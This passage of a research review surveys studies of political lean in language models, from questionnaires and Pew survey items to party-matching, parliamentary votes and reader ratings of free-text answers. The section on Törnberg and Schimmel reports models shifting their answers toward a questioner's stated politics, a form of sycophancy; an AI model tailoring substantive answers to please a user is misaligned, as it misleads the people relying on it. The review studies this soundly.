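| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

They conclude that ordinary models are much less biased than earlier studies claimed. That is fair if bias means taking sides when the prompt doesn't demand it. The table doesn't show that the models would be neutral if they did answer. GPT-3.5 took a position in only about eight of its 105 replies to the average statement, so there is little evidence about which way it leans.

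The original Llama scored between its two tuned versions, which is also weak evidence of neutrality. The researchers trained the tuned versions on partisan text and instructed them to express partisan values, so a model with a moderate lean in either direction would fall between them too. The scale's centre depends on how strongly they tuned each side. Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge that its results depend on the baselines. The two-stage design still improves on Rozado's method of retrying until the model answers, because it shows both how often a model takes a side and which side it takes.

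### Who seems to be asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel changed the person asking, whereas the experiments described so far changed the question or the answer format. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. Developers may encourage it without meaning to, because post-training rewards replies that people rate highly and people tend to like agreement.

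In April 2026, researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Besides the Political Compass and the Pew quiz, they used 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers. For each survey question, they measured the *Wasserstein distance* between the model's answers and those of each party's supporters. This is the amount of probability that must move along the ordered options to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by how far it must move.

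They then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties and put one sentence in front of each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options did not change. In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

| Asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one wanted |
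|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was presented as conservative, all six models gave answers closer to the Republicans' on most of these questions, and five moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass. The sentence presenting the asker as conservative moved the answers eight times as far as the one presenting the asker as progressive. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left.

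Törnberg and Schimmel argue that an ordinary test prompt is not neutral. When asked who was likely to be asking the question, the models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94 per cent of replies, mostly because of the multiple-choice format. On this view, the default left lean arises partly because the models adapt their answers to an academic who seems to expect left-wing ones.

The evidence that models adapt to a conservative asker is strong. The sentence could also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and the researchers accept that this probably plays some part. But the answers also moved to the right, though less far, when the asker only claimed to work at the conservative Heritage Foundation, which is harder to read as an instruction. The researchers also point out that the models furthest to the left by default shifted right the most, with a correlation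 of 0.80. This is less persuasive because there are only six models, and the same pattern would appear if every model followed an instruction and ended up in roughly the same conservative place.

The evidence that the default lean is an attempt to please the asker is weaker. When the models rated the likely asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint. A model might also report its own answer as the one the asker wants. The best check is to replace the supposed academic with someone else, which Törnberg and Schimmel did with three non-partisan askers. A student doing homework made no difference on average. An "ordinary American" and a retiree with a postal survey moved the answers about 0.03 away from the Democrats', compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Individual models varied, and GPT-5 moved noticeably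 for the ordinary American. But if the lean were mainly an attempt to please academics, the retiree should have reduced it much more. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt.

A test with one type of asker can miss large differences between models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same default score on the Political Compass, −1.12 and −1.07 on a scale from −2 to +2. With a conservative asker, GPT-4o scored −0.50 and GPT-5 scored +0.47. An audit that reported only the default scores would therefore miss that conservative users who mention their politics would get quite different answers from the two models. Testing several identities may not be enough, because users also state opinions. *Framing the Narrative* cites *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) for the finding that a model's susceptibility to a user's identity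 need not match its susceptibility to the user's opinions.

### How much averaging restores

Studies can address these criticisms by using more than one prompt. The study of 300 set-ups did this, as did *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which used 11 wordings in each of 14 languages. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) used 50 paraphrases of each question and also tried to make the task clearer by putting examples before the question of interest. The examples came from 60 questions in a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with answers from real candidates. They should help most with base models, which may otherwise not treat the prompt as a question to answer.

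With many prompts, researchers can report how uncertain the average score is. If scores vary across 300 independent prompts with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the mean is 1/√300, or about 0.06 points, which is precise enough to distinguish most models. But this error describes the average only for that collection of prompts. If all 300 force a choice, researchers can't infer from it how the model would respond when free to decline.

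Researchers can also measure how much a model's answers vary for no political reason and subtract that amount. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether a model judges the same act in an international conflict differently when two countries swap places. Rewording only the opening sentence of the prompt already changed the replies considerably. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points to the difference on the paper's 15-point index, and only this excess is evidence of bias. A left-right test could use the same control.

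Some results stay the same when the question is reworded. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that smaller models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when the prompt changed, but the models' overall ideological positions remained stable. In the study by Alali and colleagues, a model's stance on an issue was the same under every prompting method in 118 of 216 cases. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five of the 24 issues, while Mistral 7B changed on 19. Reversing a statement's meaning is a harder test than paraphrasing it, because a consistent model should then reverse its answer. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), earlier work on voting-advice statements found that larger models were more robust than smaller ones but still unreliable on these reversals.

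However, a model's score can change even when its answers are largely stable. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, answers to the original Political Compass and to a paraphrased version had an agreement of 0.92 to 0.94, but the English economic scores of four models moved 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. A complete reversal on one economic item shifts the score by about 1.1 points, so little more than two reversals would produce the largest of these changes. Comparisons between languages also depended on the wording. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the official test, but this gap disappeared on the paraphrased one.

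Averaging over prompts therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the direction of the lean than of its size. Larger models score left of centre under most wordings, in many languages and when the asker is non-partisan. Random answers or a preference for certain option positions could not produce that result. A difference of a point or so between two models is much less reliable unless both answered the same items under the same range of prompts.

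Averaging also works only for differences that researchers have reason to treat as noise, such as the choice between "view" and "opinion". It does not work for the asker's politics. GPT-5's default score and its score with a conservative asker average to −0.30, which matches neither score.

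## Comparing models with real parties and politicians

The zero point of a political quiz depends on who wrote the items, so a score such as −3.7 is hard to relate to actual politics. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving models material that parties have already responded to. They can then report which parties a model resembles and let specialists on each country judge how far left or right those parties are.

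### Voting advice applications

A voting advice application is a website that asks voters about current policy proposals and shows how closely each party agrees with them. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, more than 26 million times for the 2025 federal election. The parties supply official answers to its 38 statements. A voter chooses agree, neutral or disagree for each statement, can give some double weight, and receives a percentage match with every party.

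Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the 38 statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek's chat model and Grok 3 mini, asking each question 100 times. They then calculated how often the model's answer was identical to a party's, counting refusals as mismatches:

| Party | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 58% | 66% | 37% | 61% |
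| Greens | 58% | 84% | 39% | 63% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 55% | 76% | 42% | 71% |
| FDP (free-market liberal) | 34% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26% | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| AfD (far right) | 11% | 26% | 11% | 26% |

Grok 3 mini, tested only in English, matched the Greens on 66 per cent of the statements and the AfD on 11 per cent, even though xAI's leadership had said it wanted a less "woke" model.

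A model that picked among the three options at random would match any party on about a third of the 38 statements, or 12 to 13. Matching the AfD on only 4 is well below chance, which is evidence of disagreement. DeepSeek's best English score, 16 matches with the SPD, is much weaker evidence of agreement because it is only slightly above chance.

Switching to German raised the models' agreement with every party, including the AfD, so the change can't simply be a move to the left. The models answered "neutral" more often than the parties did, and a neutral answer usually matches no party, so agreement may have risen because the models gave fewer neutral answers in German. The differences between the best-matching parties are also small. GPT-3.5 in German agreed with the Greens on 32 statements and with the SPD on 29, which places it near the centre-left parties but doesn't align it with one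 in particular.

Other German studies also find that models lean left. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) reports a left-green tendency in every model it covers, and *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that the lean on the Wahl-O-Mat grows with model size. *GermanPartiesQA* also reports that telling a model "I am" a certain politician changed its answers about as much as telling it "You are" that politician. The paper therefore describes the change more as adaptation to the context than as sycophancy toward the user.

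### When the model gives the advice

A model that agrees with the Greens might not tell people to vote for them. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in 2025. For each voter, the model received positions from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and a rating of each issue's importance. It then had to recommend a party.

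For comparison, they calculated the closest party from expert ratings of party positions. A voter's closeness to party j is

closeness = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂|x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + w₃|x₃ − z₃ⱼ|)

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position and w is the importance the voter gives it. A two-point disagreement on an issue with importance 5 costs ten points, and perfect agreement on everything gives zero.

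Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70 per cent of voters. But it recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of voters, compared with about 20 per cent under the formula, and Die Linke to 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose closest party was the CDU/CSU or the FDP. When Gemini and the formula differed, Gemini usually still chose a party on the same side of politics.

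Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may be prominent in the training data, or that Gemini may place the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than experts do. The second explanation fits a weakness that Attia and Chudziak (2026) describe in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*. They asked seven models how much parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised various issues in their manifestos. The models identified which of four parties emphasised an issue most in 58.1 per cent of cases, against 22.2 per cent for the best fixed guess. They placed a single party correctly on a four-step scale in only 22.4 per cent of cases, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 37.9 per cent. Finding the party nearest to a voter requires knowing how far apart the parties are, as well as their order. The link to the AfD result is only an analogy, because emphasising an issue is different from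 taking a position on it.

Chatbots' voting advice can also err towards the left and the right at once. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *AP warns* (2025), compared four chatbots with two Dutch voting advice applications before the October 2025 election. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent. Dutch News, in *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), reports a split of 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. A left-right average would hide almost all of this problem, because the two errors would cancel out.

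### Voting on parliamentary motions

Voting advice applications contain only a few dozen statements, and their editors choose which ones. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, from January 2026, uses thousands of real motions instead:

| Country | Motions | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
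| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The researchers kept only the part of each motion that asks for action and dropped the preamble, because its persuasive language could sway a model. They then told each model to vote for or against the motion; in Spain, it could also abstain. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also tested the Norwegian model NorskGPT for Norway and the Spanish model Águila-7B for Spain.

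To turn votes into positions, they used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10. One scale is the economic axis. The other, called GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist, and roughly matches the social axis.

The method that connects the two is *partial least squares regression*. It gives each motion a weight according to how closely the votes on it follow the expert ratings. Here is a small invented example with four parties and three motions, where +1 is a vote for and −1 a vote against:

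| Party | Expert rating | Raise the minimum wage | Cut business tax | Rename a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 8 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The average rating is 5. To get a motion's weight, subtract 5 from each party's rating, multiply by its vote, and add up the results. For the minimum wage this gives

(−3)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (+3)(−1) = −8

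The tax cut gets +6 and the holiday gets 0, so voting on the holiday has no effect on a party's position. Each party's weighted votes add up to a sum s, which is −14 for party A and +14 for party D. The last step fits a straight line from these sums to the expert ratings:

position = 5.54 + 0.18 × s

The same formula gives a model's position. A model that supports the minimum wage and opposes the tax cut scores 3.0. One that approves every motion scores 5.2, and one that answers at random with equal odds averages 5.5. The real calculation uses thousands of motions and two scales.

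To check the map, the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. The predictions accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the expert ratings, which is high given that each map is based on at most 15 parties. The map is less certain to work for something that doesn't vote like a party. In Kurtulus and Kruspe's analysis of the Wahl-O-Mat answers, the models were closest to the centre-left parties but formed a separate group.

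### Where the models landed

In the Netherlands, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on the economic scale, in the same range as GroenLinks-PvdA, the social-liberal D66 and the pro-European Volt. On the social scale they scored about 5 to 6, closer to the Christian democratic CDA than to those three parties, which score around 1 to 2.

In Norway the models were further left and more socially liberal, near Labour, the Socialist Left, the far-left Rødt and the Greens. In Spain they were slightly further right economically than in the other two countries. There they were closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan parties, ERC and Junts, and far from the conservative PP and the far-right Vox.

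The researchers conclude that the models are economically centre-left and socially progressive across countries, but the Dutch social scores don't support the claim about social views. Like a quiz score near zero, a position around 5 may also come from guessing, and some of the smaller models may have guessed. Llama 2 7B often gave "for" and "against" similar probabilities, especially in the Dutch and Spanish tests. The two GPT models were nearly certain of almost every vote, so indecision can't explain their positions.

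Simple agreement with each party gives clearer evidence of a left lean. In the Netherlands, agreement was high with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party and GroenLinks-PvdA, and lowest with the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Norway, it was highest with Rødt, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and lowest with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. Spain showed the same order, with Vox near the bottom. Random answers would match every party about half the time, so they would not produce this pattern.

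However, the lean to the left could result from a model approving too many motions. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, a model that approves motions too often will agree more with the left whatever the motions are about. Mapping an imaginary party that votes for everything would show how much of the lean this could explain.

The models' overall positions hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instruction. They tried five variations of it with the Dutch and Norwegian motions, including using "support" and "oppose" as the answers and reversing their order. Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Llama 2 7B changed a noticeable share of their votes, while the GPT models changed very few. The researchers did not reword the motions, so these tests don't show how the models would respond if they had.

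### Coalitions, memory and older models

Parties consider tactics as well as a motion's merits when they vote. A governing party may reject a motion it likes because its coalition partners object, and an opposition party may support one to embarrass the government. A model's answers don't reflect these tactics, so the model may appear to disagree with whichever parties are in office.

This makes the exact agreement percentages hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain the whole left lean. In Norway and Spain, the main conservative party governed for part of the period studied and was in opposition for the rest, and agreement with it was low over the whole period. The Dutch data cover only three years, so the objection is stronger there. Comparing votes before and after a change of government would test this directly.

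The models' training data may also have included the motions and vote results, which are public. A model that had memorized the results would tend to agree with the winning side. That could distort its positions, but it is unlikely to explain high agreement with a small far-left party such as Rødt.

Barmettler tried to measure this effect in the Swiss referendum study, where GPT-5.4 had sided with the majority suspiciously often, in 47 of 48 referendums. For models with a known release date, Barmettler compared votes held before and after release and found no significant difference in how often the models matched the result. The test is weak, though. Llama 4 Maverick matched the result in 75 per cent of the earlier votes and 62.5 per cent of the later ones, but there were only eight later votes, so one more match would have closed the gap.

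A more serious limitation of the parliamentary study is that it tested small open models and two older OpenAI models. Barmettler's Swiss study gives reason to doubt that the findings extend to newer models. Its eight large models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, leaned left on a questionnaire from the Swiss voting advice application Smartvote but not on referendums. On the questionnaire, the average correlation between how far right a party stood and how much the models agreed with it was −0.77. On the referendums it was +0.34, although it was not significant for any single model. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

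One of Barmettler's explanations is that left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects proposals out of caution ends up further from those parties. This would be the reverse of the approval problem in the parliamentary study. Testing the newer models on the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions would show whether the difference comes from the models or from the material.

Models can also misunderstand what a proposal is for. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to reconstruct the official reasons for each. Another language model rated how closely the answers matched the official reasons on a five-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged above 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. All six did well on routine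 proposals, such as those implementing EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for proposals with an unusual local background.

Lucau and Voicu argue that this ignorance is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable political lean. Their experiment supports the claim that ignorance is a risk, but it did not measure lean, so it cannot show which risk is bigger. The same ignorance may mean that some votes in the parliamentary study reflect a misreading of the motion, particularly since the models were given no preamble.

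### The effect of a name

The parliamentary researchers also tested whether models judge a motion by who proposes it. They repeated each vote once for every party in the parliament, adding only the statement that the party had proposed the motion. The *entity bias index* is the change this causes in the share of motions that the model supports. If a model supports 60 per cent of motions with no party named and 45 per cent of the same motions when told that the PVV proposed them, the index for the PVV is −15.

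Support for motions fell most when a right-wing party was named. GPT-4o mini's support dropped markedly for motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries, while GPT-3.5's responses changed most for the PVV and Vox. Gains for left-wing parties were smaller and less consistent, and some models' shifts had little to do with ideology. Mistral 7B's support fell for nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 7B tended to support motions more when any party was named. NorskGPT's support rose for the Socialist Left but fell for both the far left and the Conservatives.

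Coalition discipline can't affect this result, because the test compares the model only with itself. But a party's name can change what a motion appears to mean. A call to "review asylum procedures" suggests stricter rules if it comes from the PVV and perhaps faster decisions if it comes from GroenLinks-PvdA. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the purpose of a vague motion.

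In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) used sentences in which the politician's name should make no difference to the sentiment. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians, one at a time, into 450 sentences from European news, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The model then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative towards the person named. They tested seven models: Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and 72B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Aya Expanse 32B and GPT-4o mini. The tests were in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese and produced nearly 25 million answers.

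If the name had no influence, every politician would get the same label in a given sentence. The researchers measured how much the labels varied using *entropy*, which is zero when all the labels are the same and rises as they spread out. Entropy was above zero for every model in every language.

On average, models rated sentences naming politicians from the left, centre-left or centre most positively, and those naming politicians from the right or far right most negatively. In Llama 3 70B's English results, the left, centre-left and centre were close together at the top, followed by the far left and centre-right, then the right, and finally the far right. The effects for individual politicians were modest. On a scale from −1 to +1, John F. Kennedy averaged +0.13, Donald Trump −0.23 and Marine Le Pen −0.28.

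As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced every politician with an invented person of the same sex, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, so the names of real politicians cause most of it. A small part remained because models rated women's names slightly higher and Russian names lower, and those names are unevenly spread across the political groups.

Even so, this isn't necessarily a political preference. News reports often criticise far-right politicians, so a model may have learned to associate their names with criticism. The prompt may have encouraged this too. It contained nine worked examples. One of the three negative ones was about Le Pen, and no far-right politician appeared in a positive one.

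The pattern was stronger in larger models. Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B were more negative towards the right and far right than their smaller versions, and their answers varied less between languages. In Arabic, for example, Llama 3 8B had no significant bias against far-right politicians, but Llama 3 70B did. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the associations in their training text. The researchers had to assume that the small and large versions had learned from similar data, because the developers have not released it.

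## Judging the open-ended answers of chatbots

A model that votes on a motion or fills in a questionnaire can only choose from a list, but few people use chatbots that way. A user might ask whether the state should abolish the death penalty and get back a few paragraphs that present both positions, argue for one, or argue for one while appearing to present both. Multiple-choice tests can't score such answers, so tests of free text come closer to what users read.

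Open-ended answers are harder to score than quiz answers. A quiz's scoring key turns "strongly agree" into +2 no matter who applies it, but researchers need another way to decide whether a paragraph favours a side. They have used survey respondents, word counts and other language models, and these methods don't always give the same result.

### Ten thousand American readers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. They put 30 questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The 10,007 participants each made 18 judgements, 180,126 in total, without knowing which model had written which answer (Polarization Research Lab, *Model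 Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

The respondents compared answers head to head. Comparisons alone would only rank the models, since a reader who puts one answer to the left of another may find both conservative. The researchers therefore also asked respondents whether an answer was slanted and which way, and averaged these ratings to get a model's score, as Hall explains in *AI's Political Architecture*.

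On the death penalty, respondents rated an answer from one of Alibaba's Qwen models as left-leaning. The answer said that abolition promotes fairness and leaves room for a second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral because it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree. They rated an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly far to the right.

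On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were perceived as the least slanted. xAI, whose owner Elon Musk advertises its models as unbiased, had the second-highest perceived slant. Harrison also reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant in the models of seven companies, so the exact order of the models near neutral deserves less weight than the gap between OpenAI and Google.

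The three researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025. This time respondents rated xAI's Grok furthest to the left, and Gemini was the only major model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares ratings by party.

In the first study, the researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found these answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the model. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans. In the later ratings, supporters of each party liked answers slanted their own way more than their opponents did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest.

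### The text or the reader

A rating of slant depends on the reader as well as the text, so these ratings are better for comparing models than for finding a neutral point. Suppose Republicans give a model an average of −0.5 and Democrats give it −0.1, where negative means left. A sample with equal numbers of each puts the model at −0.3, while a sample with three Democrats for every Republican puts the same text at −0.2. If a second model gets −0.3 from the Republicans and +0.1 from the Democrats, it is 0.2 points to the right of the first for both groups, so the distance between the models stays the same in any mixture of these readers.

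The slant can't come entirely from the readers, though, because Democrats also rated the answers as leaning left, only less strongly than Republicans did. If partisans saw hostility in everything, Democrats would have rated the answers as leaning right. This is good evidence that the text contributes to the slant, at least for American readers in 2025. A British panel might not consider an answer in favour of public health insurance left-wing.

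Readers may also see a true statement as partisan, which is a harder problem. Westwood and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their results, because they mostly chose questions about values, which facts can't settle. But the method would penalise a model for accuracy on any question where one party disputes the evidence. Hall accepts this, and told Harrison that some facts or principles may have to outweigh perceptions of slant.

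Readers also respond to tone. When instructed to be neutral, the models used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some of the improvement in their ratings may come from these words rather than from a fairer choice of arguments. Researchers could test this by adding these words to a one-sided answer and checking whether its rating improves.

### Counting partisan phrases

Tone can't skew a word count in the same way. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined a word count with three other methods and applied them to 20 chat models, several base models, and two models he had trained to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT.

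The count starts from speeches in the US Congress. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "job creators" and "illegal immigrants". He had each model write thousands of policy proposals and comments on public figures, and measured how far its use of these phrases was from each party's. His measure is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is zero when two sources use phrases in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ. The score is

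score = divergence from Democrats − divergence from Republicans

and a negative score means that the model writes more like a Democrat. Take a toy case with two phrases for one tax. Democrats say "estate tax" 90 per cent of the time and "death tax" 10 per cent, Republicans split 20 to 80, and a model splits 70 to 30. The model's divergence is 0.05 from the Democrats and 0.19 from the Republicans, so it scores −0.14.

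All 20 chat models wrote more like Democrats. To check the method, Rozado used the same phrases to score a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. It is less certain that a score of zero means no political lean. RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, while LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, a model with no lean would score somewhat left of zero.

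The second and third methods used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to analyse the same texts. It labelled the policy proposals as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated the sentiment towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists. It labelled most of the chat models' proposals left-leaning and rated their comments as more positive towards figures on the left. The fourth method used three political quizzes, on which the chat models also scored left of centre.

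The quizzes placed base models near the centre, as in Rozado's earlier study, but the other three methods found a mild left lean. Rozado adds that this lean could itself be an artefact of incoherent writing. A real lean in base models would matter because it would have to come from the original training text.

Rozado then put the four results on a common scale and averaged them into a ranking. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, and xAI's Grok Beta showed the least bias, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash showed the most. A few months later, the survey respondents placed Google at the neutral end and xAI near the opposite end. The two studies tested different models, so both rankings could be right for the models they covered. Rozado concedes that a different mix of methods might produce a different order. A developer's place in any single ranking is also weak evidence about its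 next model.

### Thirty words or fewer

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* tested six newer models. Its instructions limited each answer to 30 words at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old, and banned the first person and essay titles. The newspaper then recorded whether an answer contained left-leaning arguments only, right-leaning arguments only, or both. These are the shares with left-leaning arguments only, as given in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*:

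| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and Claude in 57 per cent. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok did so more often than any other model, but it gave only left-leaning arguments even more often. Gab, a right-wing platform, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

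The models gave 180 answers, 30 each, so one answer equals 3.3 percentage points. Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22.

The 30-word limit may have caused some of this, because it leaves room for only a claim and a reason or two, and a model that would otherwise write a balanced page has to leave things out. A blogger on the forum LessWrong tested this in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* by repeating the experiment and removing the conditions one after another. The last step also removed "fringe" questions, keeping only those where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

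| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the same instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions are a flaw in the newspaper's test. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The test rates a model as one-sided to the left if it gives only reasons against conquest, though most Republicans would presumably give the same answer.

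The other instructions mattered too. When the blogger tested them separately, the ban on titles seemed to have a larger effect than the instruction on reading level, perhaps because the ban called the answer an "essay" and essays usually argue for something. The difference was within the margin of error, so this is only a plausible guess.

The left lean remains despite these limitations. A word limit can force a model to pick a side, but it gives no reason to pick the left, and GPT-5.5 picked the left 24 times and the right once. The fringe questions explain part of that imbalance, but probably not all of it. The newspaper's test is in effect a forced-choice test with prose answers. It shows fairly well which arguments a model keeps when there is room for only one side, but it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user gets a one-sided answer.

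The blogger also had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the 95 answers per model that remained in the last condition. This time they judged the whole answer, including the quality of the evidence, the hedges and the final recommendation. They rated 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5 per cent as solidly left. They rated 81.1 per cent of Claude's answers as even-handed and 15.8 per cent as centre-left. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that count as biased therefore rises from 16 per cent to 67 per cent when bias is defined as leaning towards one side rather than leaving out the other.

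### How developers test themselves

The July 2025 US order against "woke" AI left it unclear how companies could comply, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their own tests that autumn.

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each. The versions run from an emotionally charged liberal question, through a neutral one, to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, one end asks about "racist border militarization" and the other describes an invasion. GPT-5 in its thinking mode then scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

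- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully without being asked to
- refusing a political question without good reason

The worst-case scores for the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and OpenAI reports that bias scores were about 30 per cent lower for the GPT-5 models. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and the effect was stronger for liberal prompts than for conservative ones.

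These scores do not show whether a model leans left or right, so a model that echoed every angry liberal and one that echoed every angry conservative could both get 0.1. The scale also has no natural zero, because even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0. A score therefore measures distance from OpenAI's own standard, which makes it more useful for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o than for deciding whether either is neutral.

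OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. The estimate is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the share of political answers that show bias could be much higher. 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of the political ones if one answer in a hundred were about politics, and 10 per cent if one in a thousand were.

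Anthropic's test of equal treatment used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests ranged from persuasive essays, stories and jokes to direct questions about what the tested model would support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies to each pair were equally helpful and equally well argued. It also recorded whether each reply acknowledged the opposing view and whether the tested model refused.

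| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
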